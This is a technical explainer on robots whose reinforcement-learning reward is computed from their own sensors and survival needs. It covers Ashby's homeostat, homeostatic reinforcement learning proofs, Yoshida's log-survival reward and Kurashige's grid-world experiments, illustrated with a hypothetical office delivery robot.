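# Robots that derive their reward from their own sensors and survival needs

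## Why a robot's reward might come from its own sensors

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many trials shifts towards actions that produce higher rewards. The reward function computes this number from what happens to the machine, and in robotics an engineer usually writes it for one task. An alternative, with roots in the cybernetics of the 1940s, is to compute the reward from the robot's own sensors, especially those that monitor the condition of its body, such as battery charge and motor temperature. Animals rely on something similar, and a rat doesn't need a new reward function when its food moves to another arm of the maze.

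### One small robot

A wheeled robot that carries parcels around one floor of an office might have a battery gauge, a thermometer inside its casing and a bump sensor along its front edge. It also roughly estimates its position by counting wheel turns. Its state is the set of readings at a given moment, for example 40% charge, 35 °C, no contact and somewhere near the lift. Its actions are to drive forward, turn left, turn right or stop. A policy is the learned rule by which it picks an action in each state, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time.

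Adding up reward over time requires deciding how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets this by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is twenty steps away counts as about 1.2 now; with γ = 0.99, it counts as about 8.2. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) found 0.97 helpful when a humanoid only had to follow speed commands and 0.99 helpful when it had to imitate whole-body movements. Even 0.99 gives the office robot an effective horizon of only about a hundred steps, which is a problem if its battery runs down over hours.

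Q-learning, one of the simplest learning methods, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. After every step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The reward just received is r, the new state is s′, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α is a learning rate. Suppose the estimate for driving forward near the lift is 2.0, the robot hits a wall and receives a reward of −1, and the highest estimate for any action in the new state is 1.5. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the target is −1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.35, and the estimate falls from 2.0 to 1.835. The procedure is the same wherever r comes from, so an engineer can change the reward function without changing the learning rule.

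A hand-set reward for an office delivery robot might give 10 points for each parcel delivered to room 12 and deduct 1 point for each bump and 0.01 for each second in transit. This works as long as the job and the office stay the same. If the job changes to patrolling the corridor at night, the robot never earns the 10 points. If the tenants hang a strip curtain in the doorway that trips the bump sensor a dozen times per crossing, a delivery loses more points than it gains. The reward also leaves out battery charge and temperature, so the robot can overheat its motors on a new carpet without losing a point. For each such problem, the engineer has to add a term or change a weight.

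Rewards for real robots grow in much the same way. According to Seo and colleagues, rewards for humanoid walking have often had more than twenty hand-shaped terms, and *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 92% for the share of practitioners who tune rewards by hand. Newer methods learn the reward from successful demonstrations, as *Dream2Reward* (2026) does, or have a language model write it as code. The language-model system in *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) wrote rewards that outperformed the benchmark designers' own on all six tasks of one simulated suite, but it chooses among its rewards using a performance measure that someone still has to define for each task.

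A reward computed from a robot's own sensors can still be designed by hand for a single task. The usual reward for walking depends on how closely a robot matches a commanded speed, but a robot cannot measure its own speed without outside cameras or a well-calibrated estimator. *STRIDE* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) instead uses a reward that needs only the inertial measurement unit, the chip that senses acceleration and rotation. One term rewards the robot for following a commanded acceleration, with the formula shifted so that standing still earns exactly zero. Another rewards it for holding the speed that it estimates by adding up its own accelerations. Two simulated humanoids learned to walk within 14 minutes' worth of samples. However, the commanded speed, the penalty for falling and the terms that keep the trunk upright are all set by hand, and only for walking forward. The reward is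 therefore not sensor-derived in the full sense, which requires a rule meant to hold across tasks. The simulated chip also had no noise or bias, and Bohlinger and Peters expect that on a real robot the errors would accumulate in the term for holding speed.

### Inward sensing and Ashby's essential variables

Readings about the body are natural candidates for a reward rule that has to outlast the task, because the robot has the same body whatever its job. The battery gauge and the thermometer provide interoception, the sensing of the body's own condition, whereas the bump sensor detects walls and furniture. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, also counts a reading as interoceptive only if it helps regulate what the machine does, so a gauge that only lights a warning lamp for the caretaker provides telemetry instead.

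Most of the vocabulary comes from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, whose *Design for a Brain* (1952) sought a definition of survival that an experimenter could apply without referring to minds or purposes. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one has little effect, but he soon dies if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 mm of mercury to 30. Ashby used the term essential variables for quantities like blood pressure that are closely tied to survival and to one another. He proposed to identify them by displacing each variable and observing whether the disturbance fades or grows until the organism has turned into something very different. An animal survives as long as its essential variables stay within given limits, and behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them there. By that test, the office robot's essential variables include its charge and casing temperature but not the scratches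 in its paint.

The body's own machinery for this already had a name, homeostasis, which Moioli, Vargas and colleagues, in *Towards the Evolution of an Artificial Homeostatic System*, trace to the physiologist Walter Cannon in 1929. Ashby's leading example is blood glucose. Below about 0.06% the tissues starve, above about 0.18% other harm follows, and hormones, liver, kidneys and appetite all work to bring the level back. He saw no break between such reflexes and behaviour out in the world. A thirsty fish only has to swallow, whereas an antelope on the veldt has to search and travel before it can drink, and both are regulating the same variable. A robot that crosses a building to reach its charger is in the antelope's position. (W. Grey Walter, whom Ashby thanks in his preface, built machines that did recharge themselves.)

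Moioli and colleagues use the term "viability zone" for the region inside the limits, where an organism or an artificial agent can operate and stay alive. For the office robot, the zone might be a charge between 10% and 100% and a casing temperature between 5 °C and 60 °C. The robot earns reward as it gets closer to a set point inside the zone, say 80% and 30 °C. In the lecture slides *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, Di Paolo (2006) asks how an essential variable can go out of bounds without killing the animal, and in what sense it is essential if it can. A robot's designer can avoid this problem by setting the zone's limits well inside those at which the hardware fails, so that leaving the zone is only a warning, but the designer has to guess how wide to make the margin.

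Ashby also built a machine to test his reasoning. The homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and the position of each magnet set the current that its unit sent to the other three. The magnets came to rest at the centre and returned there after a push under some settings of the connections, but swung away to the side under others. Unusually, each unit had a stepping switch with 25 positions, whose electrical values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. When a magnet swung about 45° from the centre, a relay closed and the switch stepped from position to position until the magnet came back. The four switches together gave 390,625 combinations.

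In one trial Ashby reversed a connection by hand, so that what had been a correction now pushed the magnet further out. The first new switch position happened to restore stability. When he reversed the connection again, the unit tried three positions that failed before a fourth worked. He also tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The homeostat settled into connections that were stable with the fibre in place, but the magnets became unstable when he removed it. Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round. An ordinary automatic pilot would keep rolling the plane over, while a homeostat would change its own connections until the plane flew level.

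Ashby specified the limits his homeostat had to stay within and left the machine to find settings that worked. A sensor-derived reward divides the work in the same way. The homeostat had no reward, though, and it changed its settings only after a magnet had moved too far, trying random values until one worked. A robot that tried random wirings each time its battery ran flat would have few chances to find one that worked. Reinforcement learning adds estimates, built up over many trials, of which actions lead towards trouble several steps ahead.

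### Five routes from readings to reward

A designer can turn such readings into a numerical reward in more than one way. Suppose the office robot docks at its charger with 20% of its battery left and the charge begins to rise.

The simplest way to derive reward from sensors is a fixed rule that penalizes the robot when any sensor's raw reading enters its danger range and rewards it when the reading leaves. For example, if a 20% battery charge is in the danger range, the robot gets a reward when docking raises the charge out of that range. Self-generated evaluation, which researchers have tried in grid worlds, uses this kind of rule. The threshold can also change through habituation, drifting towards the inputs the robot has been receiving.

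In drive reduction, drive is a single number that measures how far the robot's internal state is from its set points, and the robot earns reward whenever that number falls. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) presents this approach, called homeostatic reinforcement learning, as an answer to what should count as reward for a living being, a question that standard theory leaves to the designer. The value of an outcome then depends on the state of the body. If the set point for battery charge is 80%, charging from 20% to 30% earns a positive reward and charging from 80% to 90% earns a negative one, as a second dinner does for an animal that is already full.

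A reward based on survival probability depends at each step on how likely the robot is to keep working, given its internal state. The first few per cent of battery charge raise the reward a great deal, while going from 60% to 70% hardly changes it. This reward may be closely related to one based on a drive function, since Yoshida and colleagues report an argument by Hulme and colleagues that the drive function is compatible with survival probability curves from ecology. The walking reward of Seo and colleagues includes a crude version of the survival reward, an "alive" term that rewards the humanoid for every step it stays on its feet.

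Surprise minimisation rewards inputs that are probable given the robot's past inputs, without using set points. If the robot's battery charge has mostly been between 50% and 90%, a reading of 20% is improbable, and docking returns the charge to its usual range. The same rule would favour an almost flat battery in a robot that had always run almost flat. Candia-Rivera distinguishes theories of this family, which minimise a statistical quantity called expected free energy, from interoceptive reward, which regulates energy and load directly.

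To evolve a reward function, a program generates many candidates, lets a robot learn from each, and breeds new candidates from those whose robots lasted longest. The reward for docking therefore depends on which functions were selected in earlier generations. This differs from evolving the controller itself. Moioli and colleagues evolved neural networks for seeking light and avoiding obstacles, with an artificial hormone to switch between them, but their system has no reward function for a robot to learn from during its life.

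Curiosity bonuses also come from inside the robot, and people easily confuse them with these routes. They reward unexplored states and errors in the robot's own predictions, which is the opposite of what surprise minimisation rewards, and they ignore the condition of the robot's body. A robot that ran on curiosity alone might get the most reward from exploring an unfamiliar basement with 5% of its battery left. Yoshida and colleagues regard curiosity as a complement to homeostatic reward, which makes sense because something has to get the robot to the charger for the first time. Inverse reinforcement learning differs more from these routes. It infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone who already does the task well, such as a caretaker who steers the robot by remote control, so the information comes from the demonstrator and is tied to that task. Chang and colleagues add that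 it usually needs a prohibitive amount of data from physical robots and yields a reward that is hard to inspect.

A robot that only looks after itself won't do its task, such as delivering parcels. To combine the two aims, Candia-Rivera suggests giving the robot its task reward minus λ times a penalty for internal variables that stray from their preferred ranges, where λ is a weight the designer picks. He thinks this may prevent success at the task from making up for internal breakdown, but with plain subtraction, whether it does depends entirely on the size of the weighted penalty. If a delivery earns a reward of 10 and a burnt-out motor incurs a weighted penalty of 4, the best policy is to deliver the parcel even if doing so burns out the motor.

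### Wrong reward, wrong goal

The burnt-out motor is a case of misspecification, in which the reward function gives a high score to behaviour its designer did not want. Hand-set rewards are just as prone to it. Sadikoglu and colleagues give the example of a four-legged robot that is supposed to trot but pulls itself along on its front legs, dragging its hind legs, and still earns a high reward for forward motion. The same problem can occur when the reward doesn't specify a task. Suppose the designer rewards the office robot for every rise in the battery gauge but forgets to deduct anything for a fall. The robot learns to leave the dock, drive in circles to use up a little charge, and return to recharge, repeating this all day.

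In goal misgeneralisation, the reward function is correct, but a policy that did well in training competently pursues a different goal in new conditions. Suppose the reward properly tracks the state of charge, but the charger stands beside a radiator throughout training. Driving towards warmth, which the casing thermometer detects, then earns as much reward as driving towards the charger, and the policy learns to seek warmth. When the owner moves the robot to a floor where the radiator and the charger are at opposite ends, it steers skilfully round the desks, parks against the radiator and stays there while its battery drains. This failure differs from that of the robot circling its dock because the reward stays low instead of high. If the robot at the radiator is still learning, the low reward may eventually correct its policy, provided the battery lasts long enough.

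## Theory: what the proofs show about reward and staying alive

The robot parked against the radiator gets less reward than it could. If learning instead worked perfectly, the office robot would end up with a policy that maximizes its reward. Whether that policy would also keep the battery charged and the motors cool is a mathematical question. Proofs show that it would, both for rewards based on drive and for those based on survival probability, under conditions that matter a good deal in practice.

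### Drive as a distance from the set points

In *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), Keramati and Gutkin aimed to combine two accounts of animal behaviour. Reinforcement learning takes rewards as given, while negative-feedback models of homeostasis explain why a hungry animal wants food but not how it learns to find it. The psychologist Clark Hull had suggested a link in 1943, when he proposed that food is rewarding because it reduces a need. Others had already built this idea into learning programs. Hugues Bersini's simulated agent (1994) was punished for leaving its viability zone, and George Konidaris and Andrew Barto (2006) computed reward from differences in drive. Keramati and Gutkin added a general definition of drive and a proof about it.

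They treat the condition of the body as a point H, with one coordinate for each regulated variable, and the set points as another point H*. Drive is the distance between the two:

D(H) = ( Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

The reward for an outcome that changes the body by K is then the fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With n = m = 2, drive is ordinary straight-line distance. If the office robot has set points of 80% charge and 30 °C and now reads 60% and 45 °C, its drive is √(20² + 15²) = 25. Charging to 80% without cooling down reduces the drive to 15 and gives a reward of 10. If the casing had already been at 30 °C, the same charge would have given a reward of 20. One unmet need thus lowers the reward for meeting another, which fits experiments in which thirst weakens an animal's responses for food. The example combines percentages and degrees, but the theory doesn't specify how to weight them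 against each other, so measuring temperature in Fahrenheit would change the robot's rewards.

The exponents matter as well. When charge is the only variable, straight-line distance makes every missing point equally valuable, so charging from 20% to 30% earns 10 and so does charging from 60% to 70%. With n = 4 and m = 2, drive is the square of the distance, and the same two charges earn 1,100 and 300. In their later paper Keramati and Gutkin require n > m > 1, which makes food worth more to a hungrier animal and makes the animal averse to risk, since rare large deviations then cost more than frequent small ones. (The 2011 paper prints the condition as m > n > 2, which under its own formula would make the animal seek risk.)

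### Why maximising reward minimises deviation

The proof takes only a few lines, which Keramati and Gutkin, in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), give in full. Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive after one step, and so on. The discounted sum of rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each later drive appears twice. D₁ comes in once as −D₁ and once as +γD₁, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. D₂ leaves −γ(1 − γ)D₂, and the pattern continues. Collecting the terms gives

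discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The long bracket is the discounted sum of all later deviations from the set points. The robot can't change D₀, its starting deviation, and 1 − γ is positive whenever γ is below 1. The robot can therefore raise the left-hand side only by shrinking the bracket, so a policy maximises discounted reward exactly when it minimises discounted deviation.

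Suppose a robot is at 20% charge, with a set point of 80%, plain distance as its drive, and γ = 0.9. If it docks at once and charges to 50% and then 80%, it earns 30 + 0.9 × 30 = 57. The formula gives the same total, since the later drives are 30 and 0, and 60 − 0.1 × 30 = 57. If the robot first runs its battery down to 10%, the next charge, from 10% to 50%, earns 40 instead of 30. But its rewards are then −10, 40 and 30, which discount to 50.3, so it ends up worse off. The faulty reward counted every rise in the battery gauge and ignored every fall. Drive reduction also penalizes the robot for any charge deficit it creates, and discounting shrinks the later reward for removing that deficit.

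With γ = 1, the protection disappears. The factor 1 − γ is zero, so the intermediate drives cancel and the total reward is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. Both of the robot's routes then earn 60, as would a route that drained the battery to 1% on the way. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to an hour's hill walk between a drop-off point and a pickup point. A walker who cares more about height now than later goes straight down and stays in the valley as long as possible. If every moment counts equally, the climbs and descents add up to the same total on any route. They take this as a reason why animals discount the future.

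For an engineer, this means that γ helps determine which behavior is optimal, and it can be set too low as well as too high. Suppose the charger is 100 steps away, driving uses 0.1 points of charge per step, standing still uses 0.05, and docking restores the battery to 80% at once. From 20% charge with γ = 0.99, the trip earns about 19 in discounted reward and standing still loses about 5, so the robot goes. With γ = 0.9, the recharge is discounted to almost nothing. The trip now loses about 1 and standing still loses about 0.5, so the optimal policy is to stay put until the battery is flat. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees that the optimal policy minimizes discounted deviation, not that the robot survives.

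The original proof also covers only trajectories that end at the set point. If a run stops after w steps with some drive left, the formula gains another term, −γ^w times the remaining drive. This term approaches zero over a long run with bounded drives, but not in a run that ends early because the robot has broken down.

A small change to the reward would ruin the result. If a designer wrote D₀ − γD₁ in place of D₀ − D₁ to discount the later drive, all the later drives would cancel exactly and an endless run would earn D₀ whatever the robot did. In a technique called reward shaping, designers add rewards of this form to another reward to speed up learning, because the addition leaves the best policy unchanged. Yoshida and colleagues mention a connection between homeostatic reward and shaping in their 2025 review.

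*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) derives the homeostatic reward from a more general problem, in which an agent carries a running total and the designer chooses a function to score it. The resulting reward is the drive before minus α times the drive after, which the paper identifies with Keramati and Gutkin's reward. The two match exactly only at α = 1, the undiscounted case, and the paper's objective also differs because it scores the final total instead of adding up deviations along the way. The paper's objection to measuring drive in both directions is more useful to a robot's designer. A sated animal doesn't try to make itself nearly hungry again, but a robot at 95% charge with a set point of 80% earns reward for draining its battery. The paper therefore counts only shortfalls, though the designer may still want to count deviations in both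 directions for casing temperature, which can be too high or too low.

### Acting before the need arises

Critics of Hull's theory pointed out that animals often eat and drink before they lack anything. Some even disturb their own internal balance on purpose. In a 1980 experiment, animals received a distinctive cue before each daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response from drive reduction alone.

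A simple case shows where this comes from. Suppose the office robot is at its set point of 30 °C and about to climb a ramp that will heat its casing by 10 °C, after which the casing will return to 30 °C. The robot can first run a fan to cool itself by k degrees. Its discounted reward is then −(1 − γ)[D(k) + γD(10 − k)], where D(k) is the drive at a distance k from the set point. When drive is squared distance and γ is close to 1, the best k is close to 5, so the robot cools to about 5 °C below the set point and the ramp heats it to about 5 °C above. Keramati and Gutkin report the same result for shivering before an expected chill. When drive is plain distance, however, the best k is 0 and the robot waits for the heat. Anticipation therefore depends on the curvature of the drive as well as on the theorem. It also depends on discounting, because at γ = 1 every choice of k earns zero.

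Another old objection was that food injected into a vein, or sometimes directly into the stomach, reduces an animal's need without rewarding it. In a 1969 study, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that delivered it through a tube to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin answer that animals compute the reward from an estimate of K based on taste and smell, before digestion has changed anything. That also explains how the reward can arrive in time to reinforce the right action.

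Using the estimate adds a condition to the theorem: the estimate must be right on average. Keramati and Gutkin model very palatable food by adding a constant bonus T to its reward, and they show that with squared distance this is equivalent to raising the set point by T/(2K). If a designer gave the office robot a bonus of 50 for every charging step that added 5 points, perhaps to encourage docking, the robot would behave as though its set point were 85% instead of 80%.

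### Reward as the logarithm of survival

Keramati and Gutkin start from a reward and prove a property of the behaviour it produces. In *On Reward Function for Survival*, Yoshida (2016) instead starts from the probability of surviving for T steps and looks for a reward whose maximisation would raise it. He does so because, he argues, earlier survival agents learned from hand-crafted rewards that did not guarantee survival.

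First he softens the edge of the viability zone. An agent in state s survives the next step with some probability p(s), which is high in the middle of the zone and falls away outside it. The chance of surviving a particular run is the product of these probabilities along the run. Reinforcement learning maximises sums, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum, which suggests the reward

r = log p(s)

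If a policy always produced the same run, there would be nothing more to prove. But sensors are imperfect, objects move and wheels slip, so a policy produces many possible runs, and its true survival probability is an average over all of them. The log of an average is not the average of the logs. To deal with this, Yoshida introduces a second probability distribution over runs, Q, and splits the log of the survival probability into two parts:

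log P(survive T steps) = −F + KL

The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far Q is from the runs the policy would produce given that the agent survived. It is never negative, so −F is a lower bound on the quantity Yoshida wants to maximise. He raises the bound by alternating two steps. Holding the policy fixed, he looks for the Q that maximises −F among those that some policy could generate, and then he adopts the policy that generates it. If both steps are exact, the bound never falls. Once Q and the policy agree, −F reduces to the expected sum of log p(s) over the run, which is T times the average reward. An ordinary learning algorithm can maximise that directly, without a model of the world.

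Yoshida's own example has a battery level E between 0 and 100 and a survival probability of exp(−(E − 60)²/1000). The reward is the exponent:

| Battery level | Chance of surviving the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.90 | −0.1 |
| 40 | 0.67 | −0.4 |
| 100 | 0.20 | −1.6 |
| 0 | 0.03 | −3.6 |

Eating poison halves the agent's chance of survival, so the penalty is log 2, or 0.69, about the same as for one step at a battery level of 34. Eating food never earns a positive reward and only makes later penalties smaller. An agent whose penalties stop when it dies can therefore get a higher total reward by dying early.

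The reward in the table is minus the squared distance from a set point of 60, which is minus what Keramati and Gutkin call drive. They prove that maximising discounted falls in drive is the same as minimising discounted drive. If a designer defines drive as −log p(s), this is also the same as maximising the discounted sum of Yoshida's rewards, so rewarding falls in drive and using Yoshida's reward favour the same policy for as long as the agent keeps running. Keramati and Gutkin also propose that drive equals the negative log of a probability, but theirs is the probability of finding the organism in a given state, while Yoshida's is the probability of surviving it.

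### What the lower bound changes

Maximising a lower bound on the survival probability can lead to different choices from maximising the probability itself. Suppose one plan always gives the robot a 0.5 chance of survival. Another gives it a 0.9 chance if the lift is working and 0.1 if it isn't, and the two cases are equally likely. The average chance of survival is 0.5 under both plans. However, the expected log of the survival probability is −0.69 for the first plan and (log 0.9 + log 0.1)/2 = −1.20 for the second, so the reward favours the first.

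The preference can also lower the robot's chance of surviving. The gamble's expected log of −1.20 equals that of a certain 0.3 chance of survival, so a plan with a certain 0.35 chance also has a higher expected reward than the gamble. A robot that followed the reward perfectly would choose that plan and cut its survival probability from 50% to 35%. The bound is exact only when every run a policy might produce offers the same chance of survival, and the distortion grows as the runs become more unequal. Yoshida also has to assume that p(s) never reaches zero, because a state with no chance of survival would have a reward of minus infinity.

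Some owners, such as a company with one expensive robot, might welcome this caution because they prefer predictable risks to gambles. But the caution is a by-product of the logarithm, and someone who wants the most robots to come back from a mine would do better with the true probability.

### A test on nine squares

Yoshida tested the reward in a three-by-three grid, where an agent could move in four directions or eat. Its battery lost 1 point per step, object A restored 5 points, and object B was poison. The agent could see where both objects were, what it had just eaten and which of 20 bands its battery level was in, but not which object was food. An object moved elsewhere whenever the agent ate it, and the poison also moved at random about once every hundred steps.

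Each episode began at a battery level of 60 and ended when the agent died. By the survival formula, an agent that never ate would have a 50% chance of dying by about its thirteenth step. Agents that acted at random lasted no more than about 25 steps. The learning agent used Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next. After every 1,000 training episodes, Yoshida paused learning and tested the agent for another 1,000. Its median lifetime grew with training. It ate more food, kept its battery near 60, and ate a median of zero poison.

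The result confirms that an agent can learn which object is food from changes in its own condition. It is weaker evidence for the merits of this particular reward, because the agent was compared only with random behaviour. A fixed penalty for leaving a battery range, of the kind Yoshida criticises, might have done as well on nine squares. The agent also used γ = 0.95, an effective horizon of about 20 steps, whereas the derivation concerns the undiscounted average over the whole run. Yoshida expects that other rewards with the same best policy might be quicker to learn from.

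### Bodies that run down by themselves

In Keramati and Gutkin's equations, the body changes only when an outcome changes it, so an agent could reach its set point once and stay there forever by doing nothing. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, object that neither living bodies nor batteries work this way, and that the discount factor counts actions but ignores how long each one takes. Their version runs in continuous time, and the body drifts away from its set points unless the agent acts to prevent it.

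Reward becomes the rate at which drive is falling, −dD/dt. Integration by parts takes the place of the telescoping sum and gives

V = D(now) + ln γ × J

V is the discounted future reward, and J is the discounted drive accumulated over the same period. Since ln γ is negative when γ is below 1, maximising V again minimises J. For γ = 0.99, ln γ is about −0.01, nearly the same as the weight −(1 − γ) in the discrete formula. The proof assumes constant set points and a body and world without chance events, although the general model allows for them.

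The simulated agent lived on a plane with four resources and grew tired from moving and from going without sleep. It was given its drive function but had to learn how its body responded to its actions. One neural network predicted those responses and another estimated J. After training, when the agent was short of one resource, the estimated J was lowest near that resource, so the agent had learned where to go for what it lacked.

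Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, repeat the lemma and its proof and follow one agent for longer. The agent started with very little of two resources and had to keep them at set points of 1 and 2. In a run of 6,000 iterations it began to reach the first set point, and by 8,000 it was approaching the second. In runs of up to 14,000 iterations, it kept both levels close to their targets. Early in training, however, both levels fell below zero. The simulation let the agent continue and learn from this, which a robot with a flat battery cannot do. The preprint is also unfinished in places, with the words "Need clarity" left beside its interpretation of one derivative.

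### What the proofs take as given

In their review, Yoshida and colleagues describe homeostatic policies as optimal control strategies that look ahead, and say that the framework lets an agent learn to meet several needs without a reward system defined outside its body. They add that such a policy may temporarily accept a larger deviation to achieve a smaller total deviation over time. Their example is fever, in which the rise in temperature is itself a deviation but helps to clear an infection. A robot that drains its battery further on the way to the charger makes the same kind of trade-off. These claims follow from the theorem if the discount factor is suitable and the agent finds the best policy.

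The theorem doesn't provide a method for finding it. Because the value of charging depends on the state of the body, the learner has to consider every combination of internal and external conditions. With 100 charge levels, 50 temperatures and 200 positions, the office robot has a million states, and each additional essential variable multiplies the number. Keramati and Gutkin concede that this makes learning "rather impossible in practice" without an approximation that uses the structure of the problem. Yoshida and colleagues point to a shortcut for agents that know how their own bodies run down, much as people can predict when they will be hungry, and need to learn only about the outside world.

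Exploration is also a problem, because an agent that has to experience a fatal condition to learn that it is bad will die in the process. Keramati and Gutkin argue that a learner with no prior knowledge will usually turn back in time. If it moves up or down at random, a long streak in one direction is unlikely, and each time it returns to a state it has already visited, it has learned to avoid the step that took it further out. In their simulation, an agent that started 30 units from its set point never went beyond 40 in a million trials. Among 100,000 agents followed for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61. But these agents could move their internal state one unit in either direction at any time. The office robot's battery drains by itself and charges only at the dock, so random behaviour leads steadily towards an empty battery.

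Even a perfect learner would depend on what the designer put into the reward. The telescoping argument requires only that the drive function assign a number to each internal state. If a designer typed in a set point of 5% charge by mistake, the proof would still hold, and the optimal robot would stay close to shutdown. Yoshida's derivation assumes that the agent already knows p(s). If the formula treats a casing temperature of 90 °C as safe when it melts the wiring, the policy that maximises the bound may melt the wiring. Candia-Rivera gives the designer more choice, allowing the probability behind an interoceptive reward to represent either survival or some measure of well-being.

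Keramati and Gutkin attribute animals' set points and exponents to evolution, and Yoshida suggests that evolution may also supply the survival probability. A robot's designer has to get these numbers from a data sheet, from robots that have broken, or from a search over many candidates.

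## Grid-world experiments with rewards computed from raw sensor readings

Kentarou Kurashige's group at the Muroran Institute of Technology in Hokkaido has worked for more than a decade on a method that computes reward by applying the same few rules to every sensor on the robot. The group assumes that very strong readings, unpredictable readings and long silences are bad for almost any machine. The method needs no set points or survival probabilities. The group first called it self-generation of reward and later self-generating evaluation, and has tested it mostly on small simulated grids.

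The rules imitate discomfort in animals. In *Self-Generating Evaluations for Robot's Autonomy Based on Sensor Input*, Sakamoto and Kurashige (2023) argue that strong forces tend to break robots, and that a robot can't choose a suitable response to an input it didn't predict. They count silence as harmful because a robot can't tell a broken sensor from a quiet room, and they cite studies in which people developed mental disorders after several days without sensory input.

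### Three scores for every reading

A sensor reports many times during a single action. In the simulation of Ono, Kurashige and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Generation of Reward by Logarithmic Transformation of Multiple Sensor Evaluations*, the robot takes two seconds to cross a square and each sensor reports 50 times a second, so every move produces 100 inputs per sensor. Each input gets three scores between 0 and 1, and a low score means danger. The formula for strength is

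strength = 1 / (1 + exp[(μ − (max + δ)/2) / (N(max − δ))])

Here μ is the average of the inputs so far in this action, max is the sensor's highest possible reading, δ is a threshold and N is a constant that sets how steeply the score falls. The score is 0.5 when μ is halfway between the threshold and the maximum. With N = 0.08, an average at the threshold scores 0.998 and an average at the maximum scores 0.002, whatever the threshold is. Raising the threshold therefore makes the score fall from safe to dangerous over a narrower band at the top of the sensor's range.

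The threshold moves a little after every input:

δ ← δ + β(μ − δ)

The robot habituates to a constant reading because the threshold moves toward it. With β = 0.001, each input closes a thousandth of the gap between the threshold and the sensor's reading. Ono and colleagues use a temperature sensor with a range of 0 to 100 and start its threshold at 10, so a reading of 70 initially scores 0.11. If the robot stays at 70, the threshold reaches 40 after about 690 inputs, or seven moves, and the score rises to 0.5. After about 1,800 inputs, or eighteen moves, the threshold reaches 60 and the score rises to 0.96, although the robot's wiring is no better protected from the heat than it was at the start.

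The second score measures predictability:

predictability = exp(−D²/S)

D is the difference between the input and a forecast made from the preceding inputs by support vector regression, a standard method for fitting a curve to data. Ono and colleagues set S to 20 for all three sensors, although vibration runs from 0 to 10, temperature from 0 to 100, and the collision sensor gives only 0 or 1. The score falls below 0.5 once the error exceeds about 3.7, so a temperature forecast that is off by four degrees counts as a danger. An unexpected crash barely lowers the predictability score, because an error of 1, the collision sensor's whole range, still scores 0.95.

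The third score covers time without input:

silence = exp(−d/k)

The counter d rises by one for every reading of zero and falls again when a signal returns. For vibration and temperature, k is 250, so the score drops below 0.5 after 173 readings of zero, or about three and a half seconds. A collision sensor should read zero nearly all the time, so Ono and colleagues set its k to two million, and the same drop takes almost eight hours. *Realization of Efficient Exploration by Self-Generating Evaluation Considering Curiosity and Fear Indices* (Okada and Kurashige, 2025) uses a later version in which the counter rises whenever the reading doesn't change, so it also detects a sensor stuck at a nonzero value.

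None of these experiments included a battery gauge, and the strength formula would not suit one. It treats high readings as dangerous, so the office robot would be most uncomfortable with a full battery. The designer would have to make the gauge measure missing charge instead. Even then, a robot that was usually low on charge would habituate to it.

### From scores to reward

To get one score per sensor, Ono and colleagues ignore any of the three scores that is 0.5 or higher and take the geometric mean of the rest. A sensor with no low score drops out. A running average then combines a sensor's scores over the move into one figure M, which the basic method rescales to lie between −1 and 1:

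r = 2M − 1

If the only low score on the office robot is 0.11 for the strength of its temperature reading, the reward is −0.78. Once the threshold has drifted to 60, the thermometer no longer counts and the reward is 0. The reward in this version is never positive, because the rule discards every score that would make it so.

With the geometric mean, a second warning from the same sensor can improve that sensor's score. If the temperature is also hard to predict, with a predictability score of 0.40, the mean rises from 0.11 to √(0.11 × 0.40), or 0.21. Okada and Kurashige instead take the cube root of the product of all three scores, so a fall in any of them lowers the result. But high scores now count too, so a calm, predictable square can give the robot a positive reward on every move.

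Habituation also means that the proofs about drive don't apply to this method, because they assume a fixed rule for scoring internal states. The same hot square can earn −0.78 early in training and 0 some trials later. The robot in Ono and colleagues' experiment learns values for grid coordinates, which don't include the threshold, so Q-learning treats both cases as the same state and has to keep correcting its estimates as the threshold moves.

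### Teaching through the sensors

A robot can't learn where to go just by avoiding discomfort. In the group's early work, a person supplied that information. In *Self-Generation of Reward by Sensor Input in Reinforcement Learning*, Nikaido and Kurashige (2013) had people interact with the robot through its sensors and computed the reward from the resulting inputs, so that someone with no knowledge of reinforcement learning could teach it.

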